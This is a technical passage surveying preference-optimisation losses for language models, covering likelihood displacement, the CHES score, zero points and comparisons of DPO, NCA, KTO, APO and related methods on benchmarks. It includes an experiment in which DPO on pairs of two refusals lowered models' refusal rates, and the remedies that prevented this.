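The ratio of 1 follows from shift invariance. If adding the same constant to both log-probabilities leaves a loss unchanged, its two derivatives cancel, so d⁺ = d⁻. Every loss of the form f(m) with DPO's margin therefore has a ratio of 1. Using a different f changes the size of the step on a pair, but not whether the chosen response moves up or down relative to the margin. Shift invariance allows the chosen response's probability to fall, and whether it does depends on the model's gradients.

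Losses with unequal weights can still miss the band:

| Loss | d⁺/d⁻ |
|---|---|
| DPO and IPO | 1 |
| SimPO, which averages log-probabilities over tokens | Length of rejected response ÷ length of chosen response |
| CPO, which drops the reference policy and adds a supervised term | 1 + λ/w, where λ is the supervised weight and w the pairwise one |
| DIL-BCE, which has a separate term for each response | σ(−s⁺)/σ(s⁻), where s⁺ and s⁻ are the log-ratios to the reference |

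A longer rejected response raises SimPO's ratio, which protects the chosen response from losing probability. CPO's ratio is always above 1 and grows as the pairwise weight shrinks, so it can exceed the band's upper limit and raise the probability of both responses. DIL-BCE's ratio starts at 1, when the model equals the reference policy, and rises if either response loses probability. At log-ratios of −1 and −2, for example, it is about 6.

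### How the same loss can raise or lower "No"

The gradients depend on which parameters are trained. A language model's last layer scores each token by taking the dot product of the *hidden embedding*, a vector for the text so far, and the token's *unembedding*, a vector for that token. The softmax then turns these scores into probabilities. Razin and colleagues analysed displacement by treating the hidden embeddings and unembeddings as the trainable parameters and the training steps as infinitely small.

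Suppose there are only three tokens and the vectors have two coordinates. The first coordinate represents negation and is larger for "Never" than for "No".

| Token | Unembedding | Probability | After one DPO step | After one step with a fixed hidden embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | (3, 0) | 0.800 | 0.796 | 0.802 |
| "Never" (rejected) | (4.5, −3) | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.049 |
| "Yes" | (−3, 0) | 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.149 |

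These probabilities correspond to a hidden embedding of about (0.28, 1.06). DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen unembedding minus the rejected one, which here is (−1.5, 3). That direction points away from negation because "Never" is a more negative word than "No", so the score of "Yes" rises and the score of "No" falls.

DPO also adds a little of the hidden embedding to the unembedding of "No" and subtracts the same amount from that of "Never". This part of the update can only raise the probability of "No", and the last column shows the gain from a step with this part alone. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, for a single prompt with one-token answers, the chosen token can't lose probability if training leaves the hidden embedding fixed. So with the same loss and the same pair, whether the chosen token gains or loses probability can depend on which parameters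 are trained.

Their theorem for one-token answers contains two terms that lower the chosen token's probability. The first is the dot product of the chosen and rejected tokens' unembeddings. The second is a sum over all other tokens, weighted by their current probabilities, of how well each token's unembedding aligns with the chosen unembedding minus the rejected one. The tokens that align best with this difference also gain the most log-probability.

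The actual models have the geometry that the toy case requires. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the difference between the unembeddings has a component of length 0.16 along "No" and a perpendicular component of length 3.14, so the step is almost perpendicular to "No". The perpendicular component was longer for every pair in the experiments, though only slightly for "Sure" over "Yes" in Llama-3-8B.

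### Similar responses and the CHES score

Longer responses have a hidden embedding at each token, and the theorem gains a term for each pair of positions. Its coefficients depend on the model's next-token probabilities. Over 69% of them were positive on average across three models and two datasets, so Razin and colleagues set all of them to one. The result is the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

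CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the hidden embeddings at all positions of the chosen and rejected responses, respectively. The score has the same form as g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁺‖², which makes the chosen response's probability fall when positive. Computing the score takes one forward pass over the data and no gradients.

To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank preference pairs from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and trained a separate model with DPO on each set. On UltraFeedback, higher CHES scores went with larger falls in the chosen log-probability at every point, in all the models, and training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised it. Two simpler measures failed to predict the falls: edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other) and the similarity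 of the final hidden embeddings alone.

CHES is also sensitive to response length. Almost all dot products between hidden embeddings are positive, so the sum of a long response's embeddings tends to have a large norm. If H⁺ has norm 10, H⁻ has norm 20 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, the score is 180 − 100 = 80. Swapping the norms gives 180 − 400 = −220. Filtering by the score would favour pairs with long chosen responses, and could teach the model to write longer responses. A normalized version avoids most of this by replacing each sum with an average over the response's tokens.

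The theory describes one moment of training at a time, and its main results cover a single pair. When there are several pairs with one-token responses, a pair from one prompt can lower the probability of a second prompt's chosen token, even if the two preferences don't conflict. Razin and colleagues show that this tends to happen when the model, given the second prompt, already assigns more probability to the first pair's chosen token than to its rejected one.

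### Training a model to refuse, and getting the reverse

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They trained two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse more unsafe requests, though both already refused most of them. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and an automatic judge labelled each one as a refusal or not. A refusal ranked above compliance, and a reward model ranked pairs with the same label.

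The models usually refused, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Most pairs therefore resembled "No" and "Never". After one pass of DPO over the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate on them fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Training had no other goal, such as helpfulness, that could have competed with refusing.

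The learning rate may have made the effect larger. Razin and colleagues tried five rates and chose the highest that still lowered the loss, which was 50 times the rate in the single-token experiments. A model trained at a lower rate might refuse more often. But because the loss did fall, someone watching only the loss would have thought training was succeeding.

They compared two remedies. One was to add a supervised term, which turns the loss into

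preference loss − λ log π(y⁺|x)

The other was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalized CHES scores. Both prevented the drop in refusals, and filtering raised the refusal rate more, even though Razin and colleagues had tuned λ for the highest refusal rate. The full training set had about 370 pairs, so the filtered set had fewer than 20. Less training could explain why refusals didn't drop, but not why they increased. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more brought the drop back.

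The log-probabilities of the chosen responses give almost the opposite ranking:

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO on separate human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

*Mean change in the log-probability of chosen responses over the training set*

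Filtering gave the better refusal rate even though the chosen responses still became far less probable, so most of the lost probability must have gone to other refusals. The human-labelled pairs, each a refusal against a compliant answer, caused neither displacement nor a loss of refusals. This suggests the main problem was what the original pairs contrasted. A pair of two refusals gives the model little information about whether to refuse, so the gradient depends mostly on other differences between them.

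### How much a supervised term can do

A supervised term breaks shift invariance because it makes the loss depend on the level of the chosen log-probability. It adds λ‖g⁺‖², which is never negative, to the change in the chosen log-probability. It also adds λ(g⁺·g⁻) to the change in the rejected log-probability, which can raise that log-probability too.

With β at 0.1 and a margin of zero, DPO's weight is 0.05. For the earlier gradients, the chosen log-probability then changes in proportion to −0.025 + λ and the rejected one in proportion to −0.125 + 1.5λ. Both fall if λ is below 0.025, and both rise if it is above about 0.083. The chosen log-probability rises while the rejected one falls only between these two values, and this range is the disentanglement band.

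A λ that works at the start can be too large later, because DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows while λ stays the same. At a margin of 3, with the same gradients and a λ of 0.05, the log-probabilities of both responses rise, but the rejected one's rises faster, so the supervised term causes the margin to shrink. Chen and colleagues observed this kind of joint rise when they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with CPO, whereas DPO and IPO often lowered both log-probabilities.

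Chen and colleagues propose *reward calibration*, which rescales the two gradients during training so that d⁺/d⁻ equals ‖g⁻‖/‖g⁺‖, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. In the example this ratio is 2. The rescaling changes the updates but not the loss's value. To save time, the method estimates the lengths of the gradients from the model's last layers and averages the ratio over recent steps.

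Calibration improved finished models most when the original run had gone badly. With Mistral-7B, it raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3% to 36.4%, but the uncalibrated run had failed. That model scored 22.7% on ARC, about what guessing would give on a set of mostly four-option science questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, where ordinary DPO worked, the average rose only from 44.8% to 45.3%. SimPO on Mistral-7B gained 0.01 points.

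Removing shift invariance does not guarantee a better path either. DDRO, another loss with separate terms for the two responses, left the band on Pythia-2.8B. On Mistral-7B it scored zero on both maths benchmarks until calibration restored its performance. So a loss can distinguish both responses becoming less probable from both becoming more probable and still train badly, if its two weights don't suit the gradients. DPOP, DPO-Shift and PRO also change the loss to keep chosen responses probable.

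### Rival explanations

Ren and Sutherland had earlier proposed that the softmax itself causes displacement. As Razin and colleagues describe Ren and Sutherland's *squeezing effect*, lowering an improbable response moves most of the freed probability to responses that are already likely. Suppose four responses have probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, where the second is the chosen response and the last is the rejected one. If each response has its own score, a small gradient step taken only to lower the rejected log-probability changes the four log-probabilities in the proportions +0.15, −0.15, −0.36 and −1.44. The most likely response gains probability, and the other three, including the chosen one, lose it.

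But DPO also raises the chosen response in the same step. With both parts included, the chosen log-probability rises by 0.71 in the same units. The proof about fixed hidden embeddings covers this case, and Razin and colleagues conclude from it that squeezing can't fully explain displacement. Squeezing still helps explain where probability goes once something else has lowered the chosen response.

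In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) focus on the interaction between the chosen and rejected gradients, which they regard as a source of instability. Their three properties are a drastic drop in the rejected response's likelihood, a degradation of learning into mere suppression of responses, and a dispersion of probability to unseen responses. In the single-token experiments, though, the chosen token's probability fell even in runs whose loss decreased throughout, so it can fall without visible instability.

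One argument for such an imbalance uses derivatives with respect to the probabilities, which can mislead by themselves because training adjusts parameters. DPO's derivative is −βσ(−m)/π(y⁺|x) for the chosen response and βσ(−m)/π(y⁻|x) for the rejected one. If their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.001, the derivative for the rejected response is 800 times as large in magnitude. But the gradient of a probability with respect to the parameters is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the factor of 800 cancels and leaves equal weights on g⁺ and g⁻.

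The lengths of g⁺ and g⁻ can still differ. If there are two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the squared length of the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the tokens' scores is 0.02 for the likely token and 1.62 for the unlikely one. Fine-tuning on chosen responses makes their tokens likely and so tends to shorten g⁺, while DPO makes rejected tokens unlikely and so tends to lengthen g⁻. But the chosen response loses probability only if the two gradients also overlap, and in this two-token example they point in opposite directions.

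Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, found a similar shift during training. They trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO and recorded the finished model's answers to a separate set of questions. They then measured how far each part of the gradient had moved the model towards those answers at different points in training. At first, the part that raises the probability of chosen responses contributed most, and the part that lowers the probability of rejected responses partly offset it. Later, the part that lowers rejected responses gradually came to dominate.

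This result fits gradient imbalance, but it doesn't show that the model got worse, because the measure's target is the model's own final answers, whether good or bad. Wang and colleagues also varied the strengths of different components and concluded that parts of the update that slow progress towards the final answers can act as regularization and improve performance. Removing the pressure on rejected responses might therefore do harm.

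One information-theoretic explanation compares the target policy, which training aims for, with the reference policy. Dividing each response's probability under the target policy by its probability under the reference policy, then rescaling the ratios to sum to one, gives a distribution of *differential information*. If the target policy is flatter than the reference policy, the ratios are highest for responses that were improbable under the reference policy. There are vastly many of these, so the distribution is widely spread and has high entropy. If the target policy is sharper, the distribution is concentrated on responses that were already probable.

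On this view, a chosen response can lose probability because the target policy is more diverse than the reference. This is plausible for open-ended writing, where many wordings are acceptable, but it explains OLMo-1B's early move from "No" to "Yes" poorly, since a preference for "No" over "Never" gives no reason to include "Yes" in the target. The DPO loss also cannot identify the target from one pair, because of the likelihood underdetermination that Guo and colleagues describe.

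Gradient overlap is the most direct of these explanations because it gives the exact condition under which a sufficiently small step of gradient descent on one pair lowers the chosen response's probability. The length of the gradients and the geometry of the embeddings help to explain when that condition holds. Squeezing concerns where the lost probability goes, and differential information concerns whether the fall might be desirable. Chen and colleagues use their formulas to find the direction of change, not to predict whole training runs, which also depend on other pairs and on the optimizer.

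### When displacement is benign

Razin and colleagues call displacement *benign* if the responses that gain probability are as preferable as the chosen one, and *catastrophic* if they are substantially less preferable. Shifting probability from "Yes" to " Yes" is benign, while shifting it from "No" to "Yes" is catastrophic. The size of the drop doesn't distinguish the two. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Yes" fell by 0.96, but it went to variants of "Yes". In Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" fell by only 0.21, but some of it went to "yes" and "Yeah".

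The log-probability of a long response can be especially misleading. After training on the filtered refusals, the log-probability of Llama's chosen responses had fallen by 27.7 on average, which makes a response about a trillion times less likely. Over a refusal of 100 tokens, that is a drop of only 0.28 per token, so each token would keep about three-quarters of its probability. The exact wording becomes extremely unlikely, but the model may well refuse in other words. Measuring the refusal rate requires sampling new responses and judging them.

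DPO has improved many models at following general instructions, so Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign there. They expect it to be harmful for maths and reasoning, where few responses are correct. Safety training can carry the same risk. A model can refuse in many ways, but when both responses in a pair are refusals, compliant answers may gain probability.

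## Losses that judge each response by the sign of its score

A preference loss can involve two kinds of sign, that of the margin between two responses and that of each response's own score. Swapping the labels of a pair reverses the sign of the margin, which changes only one of the two parts of the DPO loss. A pointwise loss uses the sign of each score, and training pushes chosen scores above a zero point and rejected scores below it. This fixes the overall level of the scores, which DPO leaves free, but it also makes the loss respond to shifts shared by every response to a prompt, which don't indicate which response is better.

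### Swapping the labels

The DPO loss for one pair is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Taking a factor of exp(−m/2) out of the bracket leaves exp(m/2) + exp(−m/2), which is 2 cosh(m/2). Hence

−log σ(m) = −m/2 + log(2 cosh(m/2))

At a margin of 2 the two terms are −1 and 1.127, and the loss is 0.127. Swapping the labels turns −1 into +1 and leaves 1.127 unchanged, so the loss becomes 2.127. The cosh term is the same as the bracketed term in the split by Guo and colleagues. It equals log 2 plus the KL divergence from a fair coin to a coin that lands heads with probability σ(m).

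Any function f of the margin m splits into a part that changes sign when m does, and so depends on the label, and a part that does not. For the squared loss (m − 1)², these parts are −2m and m² + 1. For the logistic loss, the label-dependent part is −m/2. Both label-dependent parts are linear, so each separates into one term for each response. For example, −m/2 equals −s⁺/2 + s⁻/2, where s⁺ and s⁻ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The hinge loss lacks this property once the margin exceeds 1.

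Guo and colleagues average the split over all pairs of responses to a prompt. Let w(y) be the share of comparisons that y wins, minus one half, so that a response that wins 80% of the time has w = 0.3. The average loss is then

−average of w(y)·s(y) + ½ · average of log(2 cosh((s(y₁) − s(y₂))/2))

The loss uses raters' judgements only through w, a number attached to a single response. A thumbs-up or a rating out of ten can replace w, so the same loss also works on unpaired data.

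The formula also shows where the missing constraint is. If both averages cover only labelled responses, adding a constant c to all their scores changes neither term. The first term changes by c times the average of w, which is zero because every win is another response's loss, and the second contains only differences. If the second average also covers unlabelled responses, shifting the labelled scores changes their differences from the unlabelled ones. In the three-response example, the two extra pairs add 0.32 to the cosh term for the high policy and 3.66 for the low one, measured from the term's minimum.

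PRO gets this effect with little computation by using a single stand-in for all unlabelled responses, the *hyper response*. A long response has a very small probability, about 10⁻⁴³ for 100 tokens that each have log-probability −1. The hyper response therefore has a probability of almost exactly one under both the trained model and the reference policy. This makes its score almost exactly zero, so comparing a labelled response with it amounts to comparing the labelled response's score with zero.

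For pairwise data, Guo and colleagues show that one setting of PRO equals DPO with invented ties between each labelled response and the hyper response. With one long pair per prompt, this is proportional to

−log σ(m) + k · [log(2 cosh(s⁺/2)) + log(2 cosh(s⁻/2))]

where k is a positive weight. The bracket pulls both scores towards zero. With k = 1, and if the scores could move freely, the minimum would be at about +0.76 for the chosen response and −0.76 for the rejected one. The decomposition by label thus leads to a loss that depends on each response's own score.

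### Where each loss puts its zero point

Other losses directly compare each score with a fixed value. In the table, ℓ is the plain log-ratio to the reference policy, so s = βℓ. ASFT uses no reference policy, and its score is the log-odds o = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities.

| Loss | Formula for one pair | Zero point |
|---|---|---|
| NCA | −log σ(s⁺) − ½ log σ(−s⁺) − ½ log σ(−s⁻) | s = 0, the reference probability |
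| KTO | [1 − σ(s⁺ − z)] + [1 − σ(z − s⁻)] | s = z, which is β times an estimated KL divergence |
| APO-Zero | −σ(s⁺) + σ(s⁻) | s = 0 |
| Cal-DPO | −log σ(ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻) + (ℓ⁺ − 1/(2β))² + (ℓ⁻ + 1/(2β))² | ℓ = 0, with targets 1/(2β) above and below it |
| ASFT | −log σ(o⁺) − log σ(−o⁻) | o = 0, where p is one half |

*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) derives NCA from the problem of classifying whether a response came from the ideal policy or the reference policy. The classifier assigns probability σ(s) to the ideal policy, so a score of zero means the two are equally likely. Two terms in the loss contain the chosen response's score, s⁺. One pushes it up and the other pushes it down, and they balance at σ(s⁺) = 2/3, where s⁺ = log 2 ≈ 0.69. The loss always pushes the rejected response's score down.

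*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) takes its zero point from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO uses the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference policy as that point. If training raises a good response's probability in a way that also raises the divergence, the zero point rises too and the loss barely improves. Because sampling from the model to measure the divergence is slow, KTO estimates it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with a response to a different prompt, averaging the log-ratios and replacing a negative average with zero. KTO needs only a good-or-bad label for each response; the table shows the loss applied to both members of a pair with equal weights.

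In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) keep the zero point at the reference probability. On paired data, APO-Zero is KTO with z = 0, apart from a constant. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves recommend z = 0 when the model has already trained on the good responses.

The formulas for Cal-DPO and ASFT follow Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. Cal-DPO's two squares can be rewritten as

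½(ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻ − 1/β)² + ½(ℓ⁺ + ℓ⁻)²

The first square is half an IPO loss with a target margin of 1/β, and it is invariant to shifts. Only the second square fixes the level, and it has the same form as the term added in one version of C2-DPO. ASFT's formula simplifies to −log p⁺ − log(1 − p⁻), the standard cross-entropy loss for a classifier trained to label the chosen response positive and the rejected one negative.

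In theory, the right zero point depends on the prompt. The optimal policy for a reward r has the implicit reward r(x, y) − β log Z(x), so a response should gain probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x). DPO does not have to compute β log Z(x) because it cancels within a pair. The three responses from the earlier example, with rewards 0, 0.69 and 1.39, have implicit rewards of −0.69, 0 and 0.69 at the optimum. If a rater compares only the two worst responses, the chosen one should end exactly at its reference probability. If the reference policy had favoured the best response more strongly, the chosen one should end below its reference probability. A loss with a zero point at s = 0 would push the chosen response's probability up in both cases.

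NCA's optimum includes log Z(x) when there are unlimited responses from the reference policy. With a single pair, NCA has to estimate Z(x) from two responses, one of which is always the winner, and this gives the target of log 2.

### What a shift does to each loss

In the next table, the chosen score starts at 1 and the rejected score at −1. Both then shift down or up by 2, so the margin stays at 2. The values use β = 1 and a fixed KTO zero point of 0.5.

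| Loss | Scores (1, −1) | Scores (−1, −3) | Scores (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| NCA | 1.13 | 1.49 | 2.23 |
| KTO | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| APO-Zero | −0.46 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Cal-DPO | 0.63 | 8.63 | 8.63 |
| ASFT | 0.63 | 1.36 | 1.36 |

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that equivalent rewards, which differ only by a function of the prompt, can give different distributions of the value that KTO assigns to responses. They regard this as an advantage of KTO, since preference probabilities alone can't determine how good a response is. The theorem assumes a fixed zero point. If the zero point were the average score for the prompt, it would move with the shift and cancel it. KTO estimates the zero point by averaging over a batch of m prompts, so a shift of c on one prompt moves the estimate by at most c/m.

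The chosen response can still lose probability at the first step when the loss has a zero point. At the reference policy, where both scores are zero, NCA, APO-Zero and Cal-DPO weight the two responses equally, just as DPO does. The losses differ once the chosen response's probability has fallen. Suppose β is 0.1 and the response's log-probability has dropped by 50, so its score is −5. NCA's weight on raising the response has grown from 0.25 at the start to 0.99, while APO-Zero's has shrunk from 0.25 to 0.007. KTO's weight shrinks in the same way, and Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this protects the model from mislabelled examples, at the risk of ignoring hard but correct ones. KTO and APO-Zero therefore do little to correct a large drop in the chosen response's probability.

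### When raising the chosen response helps

Chen, He and colleagues tested NCA on UltraInteract, a set of preference pairs for reasoning tasks. The probability of chosen responses fell under DPO and rose under NCA. Average scores over eight reasoning, coding and maths benchmarks were higher after NCA than after DPO for both models, although DPO lowered the average only for the larger one:

| Starting model | Before | After DPO | After NCA |
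|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

Chen, He and colleagues attribute the gap to the likelihood of the chosen response, because in reasoning data that response is often the correct solution. They think DPO may be better suited to general instructions, where the labels only compare responses.

KTO's results suggest another possible cause. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback, KTO reached 53.5% on GSM8K and DPO 40.0%. Removing the KL term from the zero point lowered KTO's score by 4 points. Replacing its σ with log σ, which restores DPO's curve but still judges each response separately, lowered the score by 11 points, to 42.5%. So most of KTO's advantage here came from giving less weight to extreme examples, and judging responses separately would explain little of it.

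Raising the chosen response can also be the wrong aim. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the example of a pair whose answers deserve 8 and 6 out of 10, used to train a model that already writes answers worth 9. About 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback come from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For such data they propose APO-Down:

σ(s⁺) − σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

At the reference policy, the two terms' effects on the chosen score cancel, so only the rejected score changes. As the margin grows, the second term's upward effect weakens and the first term lowers the chosen score.

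They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on several datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. In one, the chosen response was GPT-4-turbo's light revision of the model's own answer. In another, the pairs were existing UltraFeedback responses, mostly from weaker models. The table gives the change in accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers.

| Loss | Revised answers: best | Revised answers: mean | Weaker models' answers: best | Weaker models' answers: mean |
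|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.55 | −1.68 | +1.10 | −0.74 |
| Paired KTO | +2.15 | +0.79 | −1.00 | −2.89 |
| APO-Zero | +7.65 | +2.93 | +0.80 | −1.99 |
| APO-Down | −1.05 | −5.22 | +2.70 | +0.64 |

*Change in percentage points; best and mean over 18 checkpoints*

The argument predicts this reversal between the datasets. The "best" columns are inflated because the top checkpoint was chosen using the benchmark itself, but the means show the same reversal. All runs used a β of 0.1 and one learning rate, so some losses may have been further from their best settings than others. A zero point doesn't help if the pairs differ in too many irrelevant ways. On another dataset, where GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answers from scratch, all four losses lowered the score on this version of the benchmark.

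### Partial breaks: DPOP and DPO-Shift

DPOP, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, breaks shift invariance on one side only. It reduces the margin by a penalty when the chosen response falls below its reference probability:

−log σ(m − λ · max(0, −s⁺))

When the chosen response's probability is above its reference probability, the penalty is zero, and scores of (3, 1) and (1, −1) have the same loss, as in DPO. When it is below, the ratio of the weights on the two responses, d⁺/d⁻, rises from 1 to 1 + λ. With the gradients in the earlier numerical example, the update would make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely only if λ were between 0.5 and 1.67.

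Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected score by a factor κ between 0 and 1:

−log σ(s⁺ − κs⁻)

This raises d⁺/d⁻ to 1/κ everywhere. A shift of c in both scores now changes the loss, but only through (1 − κ)c. With κ = 0.95, moving the scores from (1, −1) to (−1, −3) raises the loss from 0.133 to 0.146. The loss has no zero point, and the scores can still move along one direction without changing it. Scores of (0, 0) and (−9.5, −10) have the same loss, so both responses can lose a great deal of probability together.

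In a single gradient step from the reference policy, DPO-Shift leaves out a fraction 1 − κ of DPO's push against the rejected response. Relative to DPO, this changes the chosen log-probability in proportion to (1 − κ)(g⁺·g⁻) and the margin in proportion to (1 − κ)(g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²). Yang and colleagues computed both quantities for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback test pairs, after supervised training. The first was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the second was negative for 81.7%, so DPO-Shift usually leaves the chosen log-probability higher and the margin smaller than DPO does.

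The trained models show the trade-off. On MT-Bench, where a judge model rates answers to conversational questions out of 10, Llama-3-8B scored 6.51 with DPO, 6.12 with κ = 0.5 and 6.74 with κ = 0.9. With κ = 0.95 it scored 6.44, so differences of this size may be noise. At κ = 0.95, the perplexity of the chosen test responses, a measure of how poorly the model predicts them, was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. This confirms the effect on the level, but lower perplexity on chosen responses is close to what the method trains for, so it isn't independent evidence of better answers. A κ above 1 tilts the loss the other way, and at 1.05 training soon produced unreadable text.

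### Eight losses under the same training

Most of these results come from papers that introduce a new loss and compare it with DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues instead compared eight existing losses using the same two stages, supervised training and then preference training from the resulting checkpoint. ORPO and ASFT normally combine these stages and have no β, so they separated the stages and multiplied the log-odds by a β. They then tuned β and the learning rate separately for each loss. Tuning β alone raised ASFT's win rate on a summarization task by 43.4 points, so comparisons with an untuned baseline can be very misleading.

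The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and mean accuracy over six maths benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares answers with a baseline's.

| Loss | Type | Llama 3.2 3B, win rate | Llama 3.1 8B, win rate | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Qwen2.5-14B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
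| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

With the 8B Llama model, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one, by 5.1 points on average. Every pairwise loss also beat every pointwise one with Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-14B, but the two groups' scores overlapped with the two smaller models in the table. On the summarization task, seven losses won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, and APO-Zero came first.

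Gorbatovski and colleagues report p = 0.014 for the 8B result. This is 1/70, the smallest value the test can give, because there are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four. It means only that the groups separate completely. The losses also differ in other respects, and Cal-DPO, which counts as pointwise here, contains a full DPO term.

Comparisons that hold the score fixed are more informative. ORPO and ASFT both use log-odds, but ORPO is pairwise and ASFT is pointwise, and ORPO led by 7.4 points on the 8B model. DPO and ORPO are both pairwise but use different scores, and they differed by 1.4 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues also built a pairwise and a pointwise loss from AlphaPO's score. On the maths benchmarks, the pairwise version led by 0.2 points at 7B and 2.4 points at 14B. They conclude from such results that the choice between pairwise and pointwise matters more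 than the choice of score.

The maths results contradict those of Chen, He and colleagues, who found NCA well ahead of DPO. Both studies used UltraInteract, but the 2026 comparison used only its maths part, with different models and mostly different tests. Tuning is a likely reason for the difference. In the earlier experiment, Mistral-7B's score on one set of school-level maths problems fell from 28.5% to 12.1% after DPO, which looks more like a failed run than a typical one. The 2026 comparison is the better guide to how the losses perform when well tuned. NCA may still be safer for someone who can't search for good settings, since Chen, He and colleagues found it less sensitive to its settings on UltraFeedback.

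### Offsets between prompts

Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the gap by *prompt-specific bias*, the average score of the responses to a prompt. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses score 3 and 1 for one prompt, and −1 and −3 for another. Both pairs are ranked correctly with the same margin, so DPO treats them alike. A pointwise loss strongly lowers the rejected response's score in the first pair because it is positive, and strongly raises the chosen response's score in the second because it is negative. These updates remove the offset between the prompts without correcting any ranking. A model with limited capacity then has less capacity available to correct the pairs it still ranks wrongly.

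Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the idea with a small neural network. Each of 2,000 examples had a prompt, which was a number between 0 and 1, and two responses, which were numbers standing for quality. In the biased condition, both responses gained 0.9 if the prompt was below 0.5. The label always favoured the larger number. The network took the prompt and one response at a time as input and produced a score, and they trained it with either a pairwise or a pointwise loss. They varied its hidden layer from one to eight units and repeated each setting 1,000 times.

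Without the bias, all losses ranked equally well at every network size. With it, the pointwise losses removed more of the offset from the scores, and their ranking accuracy fell behind, most clearly with three hidden units. With one unit, the results overlapped, and with more than four, every loss did well. Gorbatovski and colleagues compare these sizes to real cases that are too hard, of intermediate difficulty, or easy for the model.

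The experiment makes the mechanism credible, but its design favours pairwise losses. A score that rises with the response's number ranks every pair correctly, but a pointwise loss also requires the network to learn a sudden step at a prompt of 0.5. The experiment does not show whether an 8-billion-parameter model is short of capacity in a comparable way. Measurements on the trained language models give the mechanism some support. Pairwise losses left larger offsets between prompts in the 8B Llama model, as predicted, but results for the 3B model were mixed. The labels "hard" and "intermediate" also came from the results, not from a separate measure of difficulty.

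The tuned values of β also make prompt offsets a less obvious reason for the remaining gap. NCA's best β for the 8B model was 0.0003. At that value, a response whose log-probability has fallen by 100 has a score of only −0.03. If both responses have fallen that far, NCA's d⁺/d⁻ is 1.06, close to DPO's 1. NCA therefore performed best at a β where shifts of ordinary size hardly affect it. This fits the view that a strong zero point hurts performance on these benchmarks. The gap could also depend on how quickly each loss reduces its updates on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

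The case for a zero point is therefore weaker than the theory of likelihood underdetermination suggests, at least for instruction following and maths with tuned settings. None of the benchmarks in the comparison measured refusals, so it has less bearing on the refusal experiments of Razin and colleagues, where displacement caused training to have the opposite of its intended effect. A zero point also makes more sense when the chosen responses are known to be better than what the model already writes, as with the revised answers in the APO experiments.

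Much of the conflict arises because β in NCA, KTO and APO-Zero sets both how strongly the labels act and how strongly the zero point holds. PRO has a separate weight, α, on the term that holds the level. Guo and colleagues tested PRO with Pythia-6.9B on good-or-bad labels after discarding 99% of the good responses. With the β that had worked best on the full data, PRO won only 5.6% of comparisons, and raising β tenfold or a hundredfold did not restore its performance. Raising α from 2.5 to 17.5 brought the win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% that PRO had reached with all the data.

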